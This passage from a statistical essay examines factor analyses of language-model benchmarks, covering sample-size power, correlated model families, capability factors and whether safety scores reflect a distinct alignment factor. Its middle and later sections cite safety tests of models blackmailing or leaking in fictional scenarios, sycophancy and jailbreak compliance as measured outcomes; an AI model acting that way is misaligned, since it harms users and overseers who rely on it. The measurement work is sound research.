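where e₁₂ is the sampling error in r₁₂, and so on. The largest weight falls on the correlation between the two refusal tests, because the analyst multiplies it by 0.72. That correlation is also one of the less precise ones.

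For normally distributed scores, the variance of each e is (1 − r²)²/n. If the four errors were independent, the variance of t would be 0.574/n. They aren't independent, because all four correlations come from the same models, and including their covariances reduces the variance to 0.402/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

SE(t) ≈ 0.634/√n

Petrova and Burden reported a general alignment factor in a panel of 24 models. If the scores for that many models came from matrix B, the standard error would be 0.13 and the true difference would be 1.5 standard errors from zero, so a two-sided 5% test would detect the second factor 32% of the time. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used 134 models in its factor analysis, which would reduce the standard error to 0.055 and raise the power to 94%.

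For 80% power, t has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero, which takes about 85 models. Other reasonable tests need somewhat more. The χ² test of the one-factor model needs just under 100. A tetrad test on covariances, which is also subject to sampling error in each test's variance, needs about 120. Its standard errors are 0.16 and 0.066 for the two panel sizes.

The calculation assumes that the scores are roughly normal, that the models are independent, and that the analyst chose this tetrad before seeing the data. Scores that pile up at a ceiling are not normal, and an analyst who searches through many quartets needs a stricter threshold and therefore more models. The calculation is also a large-sample approximation, so the figure for 24 models is rough.

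Matrix B is also a fairly easy case. Keeping the same loadings but raising the correlation between the factors makes the second one much harder to find:

| Correlation between the factors | Difference between the products | Independent models for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.194 | about 85 |
| 0.8 | 0.109 | about 245 |
| 0.9 | 0.057 | about 800 |

If honesty and refusal are distinct but correlate at 0.8, almost no existing panel of safety scores includes enough models to tell them apart with four tests. More tests of each behaviour would help.

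### Correlations that disappeared

The agent-safety audit contains a real example of these errors. R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, which became +0.02 among 18. Chance is enough to explain this. If two scores are unrelated, their correlation across seven models will have a magnitude of at least 0.64 about 12% of the time and at least 0.5 about 25% of the time. The second figure matches the audit, where a quarter of random seven-model subsets reached 0.5. With 18 models, the chance of reaching 0.5 is 3.5%.

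The +0.02 estimate is also imprecise. Its ordinary 95% interval is about −0.45 to +0.48, which rules out a strong relationship but not a moderate one. Wang and colleagues calculated that with 18 models, the smallest correlation they could detect with 80% power, after adjusting for knowledge scores, was about 0.62. For a true correlation of 0.4, their power was only about 35%. A non-significant result from so few models is therefore poor evidence that two kinds of safety are separate.

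The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU also shrank, from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among 20, and chance explains this drop less well. With nine models, the 95% interval around 0.85 runs from 0.43 to 0.97, which doesn't include 0.16. The first nine models were few, and they probably also differed from the later ones. Standard errors assume that the models are a random sample from the population the claim is about, but researchers don't choose language models at random.

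The audit also tried to count factors by running parallel analysis on five scores, three for safety and two for knowledge, from 18 models. With rank correlations, the first eigenvalue was 2.04, below the threshold of 2.18 that random data exceed about 5% of the time, so the analysis kept no factors. Ordinary correlations raised the first eigenvalue to 2.44, above the threshold. A panel this small can therefore appear to have one factor or none, depending on how the analyst computes the correlations.

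### Models from the same family

All these calculations assume that the models are independent, but many models share a developer, a base model or training data. The 29 models in Burnell and colleagues' study came from eight developers, with 17 from OpenAI and Cohere. Some were versions of the same model released a few months apart. A second version that behaves almost like the first adds little information, even though it counts as another model.

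The effective sample size is the number of independent models that would give the same precision. Suppose the models form families of m members each. Let c₁ be the correlation between family members on the first test, and c₂ the same on the second. If the two tests are unrelated, then

effective n = n/(1 + (m − 1)c₁c₂)

The product c₁c₂ appears because a correlation is an average of products of scores, and two models from the same family have similar products only if they have similar scores on both tests. The better-known formula for the precision of an average contains a single c. When families differ in size, m is the sum of the squared family sizes divided by n.

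For example, if models come in families of five whose members correlate at 0.7 on every test, the denominator is 1 + 4 × 0.49 = 2.96, so 134 models are equivalent to about 45 independent ones and 24 to about eight. With 45 independent models, the power to find B's second factor falls from 94% to about 54%. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes unrelated tests, and the tests in B are related.

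The audit gives some idea of realistic values for the within-family correlation. Wang and colleagues later expanded their panel to 41 models and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variation in safety lay between developers after adjusting for capability. The result was 0.34 for misalignment and 0.57 for jailbreak resistance. If two tests both had a within-family correlation of 0.57, the 18 models in the main comparison would be equivalent to about ten independent ones, and the smallest detectable correlation would rise from 0.62 to about 0.79.

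Adding more models from the same families can raise the effective sample size only up to a limit, which is the number of families divided by c₁c₂. With eight developers and correlations of 0.57, that limit is about 25. The Open LLM Leaderboard has thousands of entries, but many are fine-tuned versions of a small number of base models, so its effective sample size may be a few hundred or less.

Using the effective sample size corrects only for lost precision. Correlations caused by differences between family averages would remain no matter how many models were tested, so the analyst still has to subtract those averages or compare models within families.

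#### Resampling and leaving developers out

The effective sample size depends on values of c that are hard to estimate, but researchers can measure the uncertainty more directly by resampling whole families. If the panel has eight developers, the analyst draws eight at random with replacement, includes all of a developer's models each time that developer is drawn, and recalculates the correlation. Repeating this many times gives an interval that reflects the differences between developers.

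Resampling developers can give a much wider confidence interval than treating models as independent. In the audit, AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance correlated at 0.72 across 19 models after adjustment for knowledge scores. If the models were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.38 to 0.89. Resampling the eight developers gave an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. The two tests are probably related, but the data are compatible with anything from a weak relationship to a nearly perfect one.

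Eight developers is a small number for this method, and Wang and colleagues treat the interval as a description, not a formal test. Each resample also repeats rows, which distorts χ². Researchers can use the method for correlations and loadings, but they shouldn't interpret fit statistics from the resamples as if each row were a new model.

A simpler check is to drop one developer at a time. The correlation of +0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer Wang and colleagues left out. The first principal component was also unstable. With all 18 models, AgentHarm's loading was +0.33 and the other four scores had negative loadings. Without Meta's three Llama models, AgentHarm's loading was −0.10, the same sign as the other scores. Any claim about whether harmful compliance belongs to the same dimension as the other scores would therefore have depended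 on those three models.

Leaving out each developer in turn shows whether a result depends on a single company, but the resulting range isn't a confidence interval. If every developer trains for safety in much the same way, dropping any one will change little, and the result may still fail for a developer that trains differently.

The choice of grouping also matters, because a company that fine-tunes Llama is a separate developer but its model shares a base with Meta's own. A sensible approach is to run the analysis once by developer and once by base model, where the base is known, and rely on the wider interval. None of this is necessary for a claim about only the models tested, such as which of 18 products scored highest, but a general alignment factor is a claim about all language models, including ones not yet built.

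### What different panel sizes can support

The figures below are for independent models, so they apply to a published study's effective sample size rather than the number of models it lists. The second column gives the smallest correlation between two tests that a study would detect 80% of the time.

| Independent models | Smallest detectable correlation | Chance of finding B's second factor | What the panel can support | What it cannot support |
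|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.59 | 28% | A description of the models tested; rough loadings if communalities are above 0.8 and the number of factors is known | A count of factors; a claim that two behaviours are unrelated |
| 50 | 0.39 | 58% | Loadings on a few strong factors with communalities above 0.6 | Ruling out a second factor that correlates with the first |
| 130 | 0.24 | 94% | Telling one factor from two that correlate at 0.6 or less; loadings with communalities around 0.5 | Telling apart factors that correlate at 0.8 or more, unless there are many tests of each |
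| Several thousand | about 0.05 | almost 100% | Telling apart factors that correlate at 0.9; repeating the analysis within large families | Showing that the factor is a cause, or that it would appear in families outside the panel |

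## What factor analyses of capability benchmarks have found

Researchers have run factor analyses of capability benchmarks since at least 2023, some on thousands of models. Across these studies, scores on different tests of ability mostly rise and fall together. The studies differ on how many factors are needed to explain the scores, with answers from one to eight, and on whether the largest factor is an ability or mostly reflects how big and how recent a model is.

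### Three factors, then one

Burnell and colleagues analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad public suite of tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The researchers let the factors correlate and settled on three, using a method that balances fit against the number of factors. The three factors were comprehension (such as summarising an article or answering questions about a passage), reasoning (such as mathematics problems and abstract patterns), and language modelling (how well a model predicts the next piece of a text). Together they accounted for 82% of the variance.

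Finding three factors doesn't rule out a general factor. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at 0.22. If a general factor produced these correlations, comprehension would load on it at √(0.51 × 0.43/0.22), or 1.00, reasoning at 0.51 and language modelling at 0.43, so the general factor would be the same as comprehension. But the 95% interval around 0.22 runs from −0.14 to 0.53, so other loadings fit about as well.

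The language-modelling factor could also be a method effect, because three of the four tasks that define it measure how well a model predicts existing text, while most of the other tasks are scored on the answer it gives.

Ilić and Gignac used a much larger panel. They downloaded results for 3,862 models in March 2024 and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Panels filtered less strictly, with 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results. The average correlation between their twelve tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human ability tests.

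The study's planned model was a higher-order one, with four groups of tests taken from a theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and domain knowledge. It produced negative variance estimates for two of the group factors, and a variance cannot be negative. A one-factor model fitted poorly, as did a two-factor model whose factors correlated at 0.78. The final model was a bifactor model, with a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance and a narrower factor that combined reading and writing with domain knowledge.

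The choice of tests probably raised that 66%. Nine of the twelve consist of questions from MMLU, and three composites of MMLU subjects correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac also dropped some questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of their test, which makes each test more uniform. They acknowledge that a narrow set of tests may have inflated the figure, so they avoided calling the factor "artificial general intelligence".

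### Anything from one factor to eight

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found a single factor that explains 75% of the variance in scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The paper used parallel analysis to determine the number of factors.

The paper also introduces new tests adapted from neuropsychology, including one in which a model completes a grid of visual patterns. Across ten models, scores on this test had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of standard benchmarks. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from −0.57 to 0.68, so the result is only weak evidence that visual puzzles require a separate factor.

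Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, reported eight factors in 60 models' scores on 44 tasks, with names such as "Domain QA" and "Social & ethical judgment". They chose the number of factors with two rules, eigenvalues above 1 and at least 85% of the variance explained in total. The eigenvalue rule can easily count noise as factors, since a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns has about 18 eigenvalues above 1. Maimon and colleagues report that the structure stayed similar when they changed the tasks and the models, so some of the eight factors are probably real. However, one judge model graded all 19 tasks with free-form answers, which could itself create shared variance among those tasks.

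Two of the largest studies used the Open LLM Leaderboard. In one, Hardy and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 language models' results on individual questions. They preferred a bifactor model, which has a general factor and a further factor for each of the six benchmarks. Many pairs of questions were still correlated among language models with the same factor values. Psychometricians call this local dependence, and it means that the language models share some behaviour that none of the factors represents.

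Hardy and colleagues also split the variance of the benchmark scores by source. About 43% came from differences in difficulty between benchmarks, 9% from the contributor who submitted the model, 4% from its architecture and 2% from its type of tuning. Most of the rest came from combinations of these. Difficulty affects all models alike, so it doesn't change their order. Excluding it raises the contributor's share to about 15%. "Contributor" is a catch-all that includes unrecorded differences in training data and tuning, and Hardy and colleagues warn against reading it as the effect of a person.

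These influences matter most at the top of the ranking. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor, after controlling for contributor and tuning, their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard's, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% remained in the top 1%.

Kearns looked inside a single benchmark, BBH, which collects hard reasoning tasks. Parallel analysis of 4,395 models' scores on 19 BBH subtasks suggested five factors. The largest took 72% of the variance the factors explained. Kearns then built a model in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores:

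capability = w × log(number of parameters) + everything else that affects it

score = loadings × capabilities + error

This model also used a transformation that allows for lucky guesses and for scores that level off near the maximum. The dominant factor disappeared, and the two largest factors now accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was illusory and only a proxy for size. But another version, with the same transformation and no information about size, produced almost the same split of 41%, 37% and 14%. So the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference.

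Epoch AI, a research organisation, assumes a single dimension in its Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one score. The index estimates how hard each benchmark is from models that were tested on several of them. The assumption looks reasonable as a summary. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, although some pairs may have had as few as five models in common. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension approximates the whole dataset well. It calls the main remaining pattern "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. Because this pattern fits one developer's models so well, it may reflect how that developer trains them more than a separate ability.

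### Whether the general factor is weakening

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the share of variance explained by the first component changes as models advance. Only 19 of the 39 models had scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K and MATH (both mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Across those 19, the first component explained 90% of the variance.

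Krakauer then dropped GPQA Diamond and grouped the models by release date. The share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% from September 2024 onward, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. Krakauer suggests that the general factor is splitting into separate factors as models specialise.

The last period contains only four models, however. With that few, even four unrelated benchmarks would give the first component about 60% of the variance on average, because it picks up chance correlations. The 64% is therefore too imprecise to establish a decline. Models from the same few months also differ less, which lowers correlations through range restriction. When Krakauer added models one at a time without removing old ones, the share never fell below 90% and ended at 93%. But the gap between old and new models raises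 the first component's share in that test. Krakauer calls the results provisional for lack of data.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the five core scores. The ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven of them were negative. Krakauer interprets this as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor had hidden, but the subtraction alone would produce nearly the same average. The component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what is left of each model's five standardised scores must add up to nearly zero. With five scores, this forces an average correlation of about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, regardless of the models' abilities.

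Another of Krakauer's analyses, which removed each benchmark's linear trend over time, gives better evidence for a second factor. Release date alone had accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in individual benchmarks. With the trend removed, the average correlation was 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, the lowest share possible with that average correlation. GSM8K and HumanEval still correlated at 0.90, and MATH and GPQA at 0.86, but the four correlations across these two pairs work out at about 0.56 on average.

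A single factor would make the tetrad products equal, but the within-pair product is 0.90 × 0.86 = 0.77 and the across-pair products are around 0.31. This pattern fits two factors that correlate at about 0.64. Krakauer's parallel analysis kept only one component, but parallel analysis of components tends to miss a second factor when each factor has only two tests. The second factor needs checking on a new panel, because this one has only 19 models and the pairs stood out only after the data had been seen.

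### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models and tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Exploratory, with correlated factors | Three factors, 82% of the variance together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Bifactor, after simpler models failed | General factor with 66%, plus one narrower factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Exploratory, with uncorrelated factors | Eight factors |
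| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Exploratory, with parallel analysis | One factor with 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 subtasks of one benchmark | Exploratory, with and without model size | Five factors, the largest with 72% or 41% of the explained variance |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Principal components | First component with 90%, or 77% without the time trend |
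| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 models, questions from 6 benchmarks | Comparison of six structures | General factor plus one for each benchmark |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies report their percentages. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) reports that, across models tested on eight tasks in Danish, one principal component explains 75% of the variance and one factor explains 95%. No single dimension can capture more of the total variance than the first principal component, so the 95% is probably a share of the variance that the tasks have in common. Kearns's 72% is also a share of common variance, so it isn't directly comparable to the 75% for the ten standard benchmarks, which is a share of the total.

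Rotating the factors can remove a general factor without changing the data. Suppose language tests load 0.7 on a general factor and 0.3 on a second, and mathematics tests load 0.7 and −0.3. The general factor then accounts for 0.49/0.58 = 84% of the common variance. If we rotate both axes by 45 degrees, the language tests load (0.7 + 0.3)/√2 = 0.71 on one new factor and (0.7 − 0.3)/√2 = 0.28 on the other, and the mathematics tests do the reverse. Each factor now accounts for half of the common variance. Both versions imply the same correlations, 0.58 within each group and 0.40 between groups, so no test of fit can distinguish them.

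Maimon and colleagues kept their factors uncorrelated and favoured rotations that give each task a few large loadings. This approach could hardly reveal a general factor even if one existed, so their eight factors aren't evidence against it. An even split in Kearns's results doesn't rule out a general factor either, because those factors may be correlated.

The number of factors found also depends on the choice of tests. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Burnell and colleagues' three factors with the single factor Ilić reported in 2023, and attributes the conflict to test sets that cover too little. Coverage probably also explains part of the difference between Burnell and colleagues' results and those of Ilić and Gignac, because narrower factors are less likely to appear in Ilić and Gignac's nine MMLU tests than in the mix of summaries, logic problems and text prediction that Burnell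 and colleagues took from HELM.

Dividing a benchmark into subtasks also reveals more factors. Kearns found more than one factor across 19 subtasks of a single benchmark, while Hardy and colleagues found that gains on that benchmark came mostly from the general factor. These results can both be true because averaging the subtasks hides the differences between them.

The range of model sizes also affects the result. When Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size predicts, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total, and parallel analysis suggested six factors instead of five. Panels that mix very small and very large models will therefore look more one-dimensional than panels of similarly sized models. Jin and colleagues found that the base model also affects the result.

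Time can also raise the correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that this happens when benchmarks have sparse data over a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. But time can't be the whole explanation. Half the models in Ilić and Gignac's main download had been on the leaderboard for less than about five months, and the average correlation was still 0.73 in the smaller panel they drew from it.

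Three of the seven studies (Kearns; Hardy and colleagues; Jin and colleagues) analysed largely the same models from one leaderboard. All three found a large first dimension, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent.

### An ability, or a trace of size and data

The general factor is correlated with model size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the factor and the number of parameters, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion. In Kearns's data, size accounted for 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. Kearns concludes from this, and from the break-up of that factor, that size had been mistaken for a capability.

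The evidence fits better with size as one of several causes of the factor. Suppose a single factor produces Kearns's average correlation of 0.64, and size accounts for 47% of that factor's variance. Removing the effect of size leaves 0.64 × 0.53 = 0.34 of shared variance, while the variance specific to each subtask stays at 0.36. The correlation should then be 0.34/(0.34 + 0.36), or about 0.48, which is what Kearns found. The match is probably partly luck, since the subtasks have more than one factor, but the drop is about what we should expect if half of a real common factor came from something other than size.

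Kearns predicted the top fifth of scores on each of the 19 subtasks from scores on the other 18. Five principal components, calculated without information about model size, gave an average squared error of 1.47. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56 and were worse on all 19 subtasks. Here too, the scores evidently share something that parameter count does not capture.

Kearns also notes that adding size improves both AIC and BIC. This shows only that size helps predict scores, which would be true whether size was the factor itself or one of its causes.

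The structural claim predicts that size acts on scores through a common factor rather than on each score separately, and Hardy and colleagues' results are close to that, with one exception. In their bifactor model, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 in the general factor, on a scale where 1 is roughly a standard deviation. The factors specific to four of the six benchmarks changed by between −0.08 and 0.07, and the one for mathematics rose by 0.13. The exception was MMLU-Pro, a test heavy on knowledge, whose specific factor rose by 0.52. Larger models seem to know more facts than their general capability would suggest, so size also affects that score separately from the general factor.

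Models that use a chat template, a sign that their developers tuned them to follow instructions, scored 1.82 higher on the factor specific to IFEval, the instruction-following test, and 0.22 lower on the general factor. Burnell and colleagues found something similar in a much smaller sample of models, where instruction tuning had a correlation of 0.44 with reasoning and −0.50 with language modelling. If tuning affected scores only through one factor with positive loadings, it would move them all in the same direction. These are comparisons between existing models, not experiments, but they suggest that the general factor mostly reflects what happens before tuning, and that tuning changes particular scores.

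Even a factor with real effects might not be an ability in the usual sense. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether theirs is intelligence, which would show on novel problems, or achievement, which is skill acquired through training. Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that laboratories optimise for known benchmarks. A model with more and better data could therefore do well on every familiar kind of test without being much better at unfamiliar ones. Correlations among existing benchmarks can't distinguish intelligence from achievement, because scores would rise together in either case. Tests with new content would be more informative.

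Holding the training data fixed would also help, but developers often don't disclose it. Burnell and colleagues knew the amount of training text for 19 of their 29 models, and the correlations between that amount and their three factors were all between −0.02 and 0.11. However, those models had all trained on between 180 and 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), a range too narrow to show much about the effect of data.

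## Ruling out general capability

The general capability that makes a model good at ability tests may also raise its safety scores. Suppose capability is the only thing two safety scores have in common, and each correlates with it at 0.7. The scores then correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 by the product rule, even though there is no safety factor.

Four such tests would satisfy every tetrad constraint and fit a one-factor model perfectly, with loadings of 0.7, but the real factor they share would be general capability.

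To check for this, the analyst needs a separate measure of capability, c. The simplest remedy is the partial correlation, which regresses each safety score on capability and correlates what is left over:

r₁₂·c = (r₁₂ − r₁c r₂c) / √((1 − r₁c²)(1 − r₂c²))

In the example, the partial correlation is (0.49 − 0.49)/0.51 = 0. If the two safety scores had correlated at 0.70 instead, it would be 0.41, so capability would explain only part of the relationship.

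Capability can also hide a safety factor. Suppose two tests each load 0.7 on a safety factor, but capability raises one score and lowers the other, with loadings of 0.7 and −0.7. The two contributions cancel, so the raw correlation is zero. After adjusting for capability, the correlation is 0.49/0.51, or about 0.96. An analyst should therefore adjust for capability even when the safety scores seem unrelated.

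### Which safety benchmarks track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely common safety benchmarks correlate with capability. Their paper's title, *Safetywashing*, is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They standardised 26 chat models' scores on 12 ability benchmarks and used the first principal component, which captured 71% of the variance, as a capabilities score. They then oriented each safety benchmark so that higher meant safer and computed its rank correlation with the capabilities score.

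| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Inferences written to fool earlier models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.78 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
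| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attacks on safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (three subjects) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

QuALITY and GPQA count as safety benchmarks here because researchers use them to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. For comparison, the average correlation between ability benchmarks was 0.675.

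By the product rule, capability alone would make ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate at about 0.82 × 0.81 = 0.67, as strongly as two typical ability tests. It would make ETHICS and sycophancy correlate at about −0.55. In a factor analysis, a suite of metrics from the top of the table would therefore produce a strong "safety factor", while a suite that mixed metrics from the top and bottom would produce an apparent trade-off between them.

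Scores on different parts of the same benchmark can correlate with general capability in opposite directions. BBQ tests for social stereotypes with short passages and questions. Some passages leave out the information needed to answer, so the right answer is that it can't be determined, while others include it. Ren and colleagues found a correlation with capability of −0.37 for the ambiguous questions and 0.77 for the others. BBQ's designers meant the second set as a check on question answering, but some developers have reported it as a safety result.

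The choice of metric also affects how strongly a safety score correlates with capability. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, adds calibration error to a term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with MMLU accuracy, while calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

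These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 26 models. Assuming the models are independent, the 95% interval for TruthfulQA runs from about 0.62 to 0.91, so the correlation is strong even at the low end. For a set of human-written jailbreaks, the correlation is −0.31 and the interval runs from about −0.63 to +0.08, so that test may be unrelated to capability. A high correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark measures only capability, since a developer with a large budget may pay for both a bigger model and more safety training. Ren and colleagues also note that a low correlation is weak evidence of whether a benchmark is good.

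### Adjusted correlations in the agent-safety audit

Wang and colleagues applied partial correlation to three safety benchmarks in their July 2026 audit. They measured capability as the average of standardised MMLU and GPQA scores. They compared the benchmarks with three outside measures: success on 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, avoidance of blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios, and resistance to jailbreaks. Each cell below covers 19 to 21 models. The first row gives raw correlations, and the others are adjusted for capability.

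| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (raw) | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge, specificity | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

The correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance survived adjustment, with the interval of 0.17 to 0.97 that came from resampling developers. The raw correlations are perhaps better evidence against a capability explanation than the adjustment is. For capability to produce a correlation between two tests, both must depend on it, and jailbreak resistance had a correlation of only 0.08 with the capability measure. (That figure is itself uncertain, with an ordinary 95% interval of about −0.36 to 0.49.)

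The 0.72 correlation is weak evidence of a general safety factor, because both tests score compliance with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues describe it as convergent evidence, meaning agreement between two tests of the same thing. A general factor should also link AgentHarm to blackmail and leaking, but that adjusted correlation was 0.13. AgentHarm was unrelated to over-refusal after adjustment (−0.01 across 17 models), so the 0.72 is less likely to come from some models refusing everything.

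The correlation of 0.72 also depends on two models with no valid AgentHarm score. Wang and colleagues tried every possible pair of scores for them, and the correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78. But if both models had scored 0.90, the interval would have run from −0.22 to 0.90, which includes zero.

The study also tested whether each safety score still predicted task success after adjustment for MMLU and GPQA. A score that did would probably contain some capability that those benchmarks had missed. None detectably did, but the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. For AgentHarm, the interval was −0.79 to +0.23.

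The correlations between capability and safety also changed with the set of models. When the audit grew to 40 models, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks went from −0.44 to −0.16. The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance went from +0.08 to +0.34 with 41 models. Neither change was statistically clear. Still, an analyst shouldn't apply a correction for capability from one set of models to another.

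### Why an imperfect measure leaves some correlation

Partial correlation removes only the capability that the analyst has measured. Return to the two safety scores that correlate at 0.49 purely because of capability. If the available measure correlates at q with the capability that matters, the partial correlation is

0.49(1 − q²) / (1 − 0.49q²)

The remaining correlation is zero when q = 1, but it rises to 0.15 when q = 0.9, 0.26 when q = 0.8, and 0.38 when q = 0.6. Controlling for a good but imperfect measure of capability therefore leaves a correlation that looks like a modest safety factor.

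*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) uses simulated data to show that controlling for an unreliable measure of a confounder can leave a false relationship. Ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools both rise in hot weather, and across 120 simulated days they correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. The false relationship was statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation.

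Larger panels make this error more likely, because the leftover correlation is not due to chance. With q = 0.9, a test at the 5% significance level would find a false safety relationship in about 11% of panels of 24 models, 43% of panels of 134, and nearly all panels of 1,000. Westfall and Yarkoni found more generally that false positives become more common as the sample grows.

q can be low even when the capability benchmarks are reliable. MMLU and GPQA had reliabilities of 0.96 and 0.97 in the audit, but they test knowledge and reasoning on fixed questions, while an agent also has to plan and use tools. Their average had a correlation of 0.60 with τ²-bench success. If agentic skill drove two safety scores and q were 0.60, adjusting for this average would reduce the correlation between the safety scores only from 0.49 to 0.38. The true q is probably higher, since 40 tasks give a noisy measure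 of agentic skill. Anyone who adjusts agents' scores should still include a test of agentic capability.

### Fitting a capability factor alongside a safety factor

An analyst with several ability tests can correct for noise in the capability measure by fitting a model in which ability tests load on a capability factor, and safety tests load on both that factor and a safety factor. Suppose two safety scores correlate at 0.49 only because each loads 0.7 on capability. An ability test that loads 0.9 on capability will correlate at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 with each safety score, and adjusting for that test directly leaves a partial correlation of 0.15 between the two scores. With three ability tests, the analyst can estimate the 0.9 loading from the correlations among them. Dividing 0.63 by 0.9 then gives the safety scores' true loadings of 0.7, which account for the whole correlation of 0.49.

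Estimating capability as a latent factor corrects for noise in the ability tests, but if those tests all measure knowledge, the factor will measure knowledge too, not general capability. The method also assumes that safety training doesn't directly affect scores on the ability tests, which is false if a cautious model refuses to answer questions about viruses. And it requires data from more models than partial correlation does.

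The results can also be ambiguous. If capability directly affects each safety score in proportion to that score's loading on the safety factor, a statistical model with no direct effects but a correlation between the capability and safety factors fits exactly as well. Petrova and Burden reported a general alignment factor that correlates at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. This could be because capability inflates each test score separately or because more capable AI models really are better aligned. Only departures from proportionality can help distinguish these explanations.

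Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) estimates reasoning and safety together for 100 open-weight models by letting the chance of passing a question depend on more than one ability. The data cover over 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. Ai2 ran the analysis without labelling the benchmarks as reasoning or safety, but the two main dimensions it found matched those categories, and the same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

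The table shows how some benchmarks correlate with each dimension. The direction of each dimension is arbitrary, and Ai2's safety dimension runs from safe to unsafe, so the signs of its correlations are reversed here.

| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildGuardTest | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| StrongReject | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
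| ToxiGen | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | −0.21 |

These figures suggest that capability can't explain why tests of harmful requests agree. For HarmBench and WildGuardTest, the product of the two tests' correlations with reasoning is 0.13, and the product of their correlations with safety is 0.78. For BBQ and WMDP, the products are −0.76 for reasoning and −0.01 for safety, so nearly all of their relationship would come from reasoning. These products are approximate because the two dimensions probably correlate slightly. An evaluator who averaged BBQ and WMDP into a safety score would be combining two tests that measure reasoning in opposite directions.

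Some benchmarks mix the two dimensions. XSTest is split evenly between harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful, which is probably why it correlates with both. In WildJailbreak, the harmful prompts correlated with safety, while the 250 harmless ones correlated more with reasoning. HarmBench's questions about reproducing copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, correlated much less with safety than the rest of the benchmark did. An analyst can avoid some of this mixing by splitting such benchmarks into separate columns.

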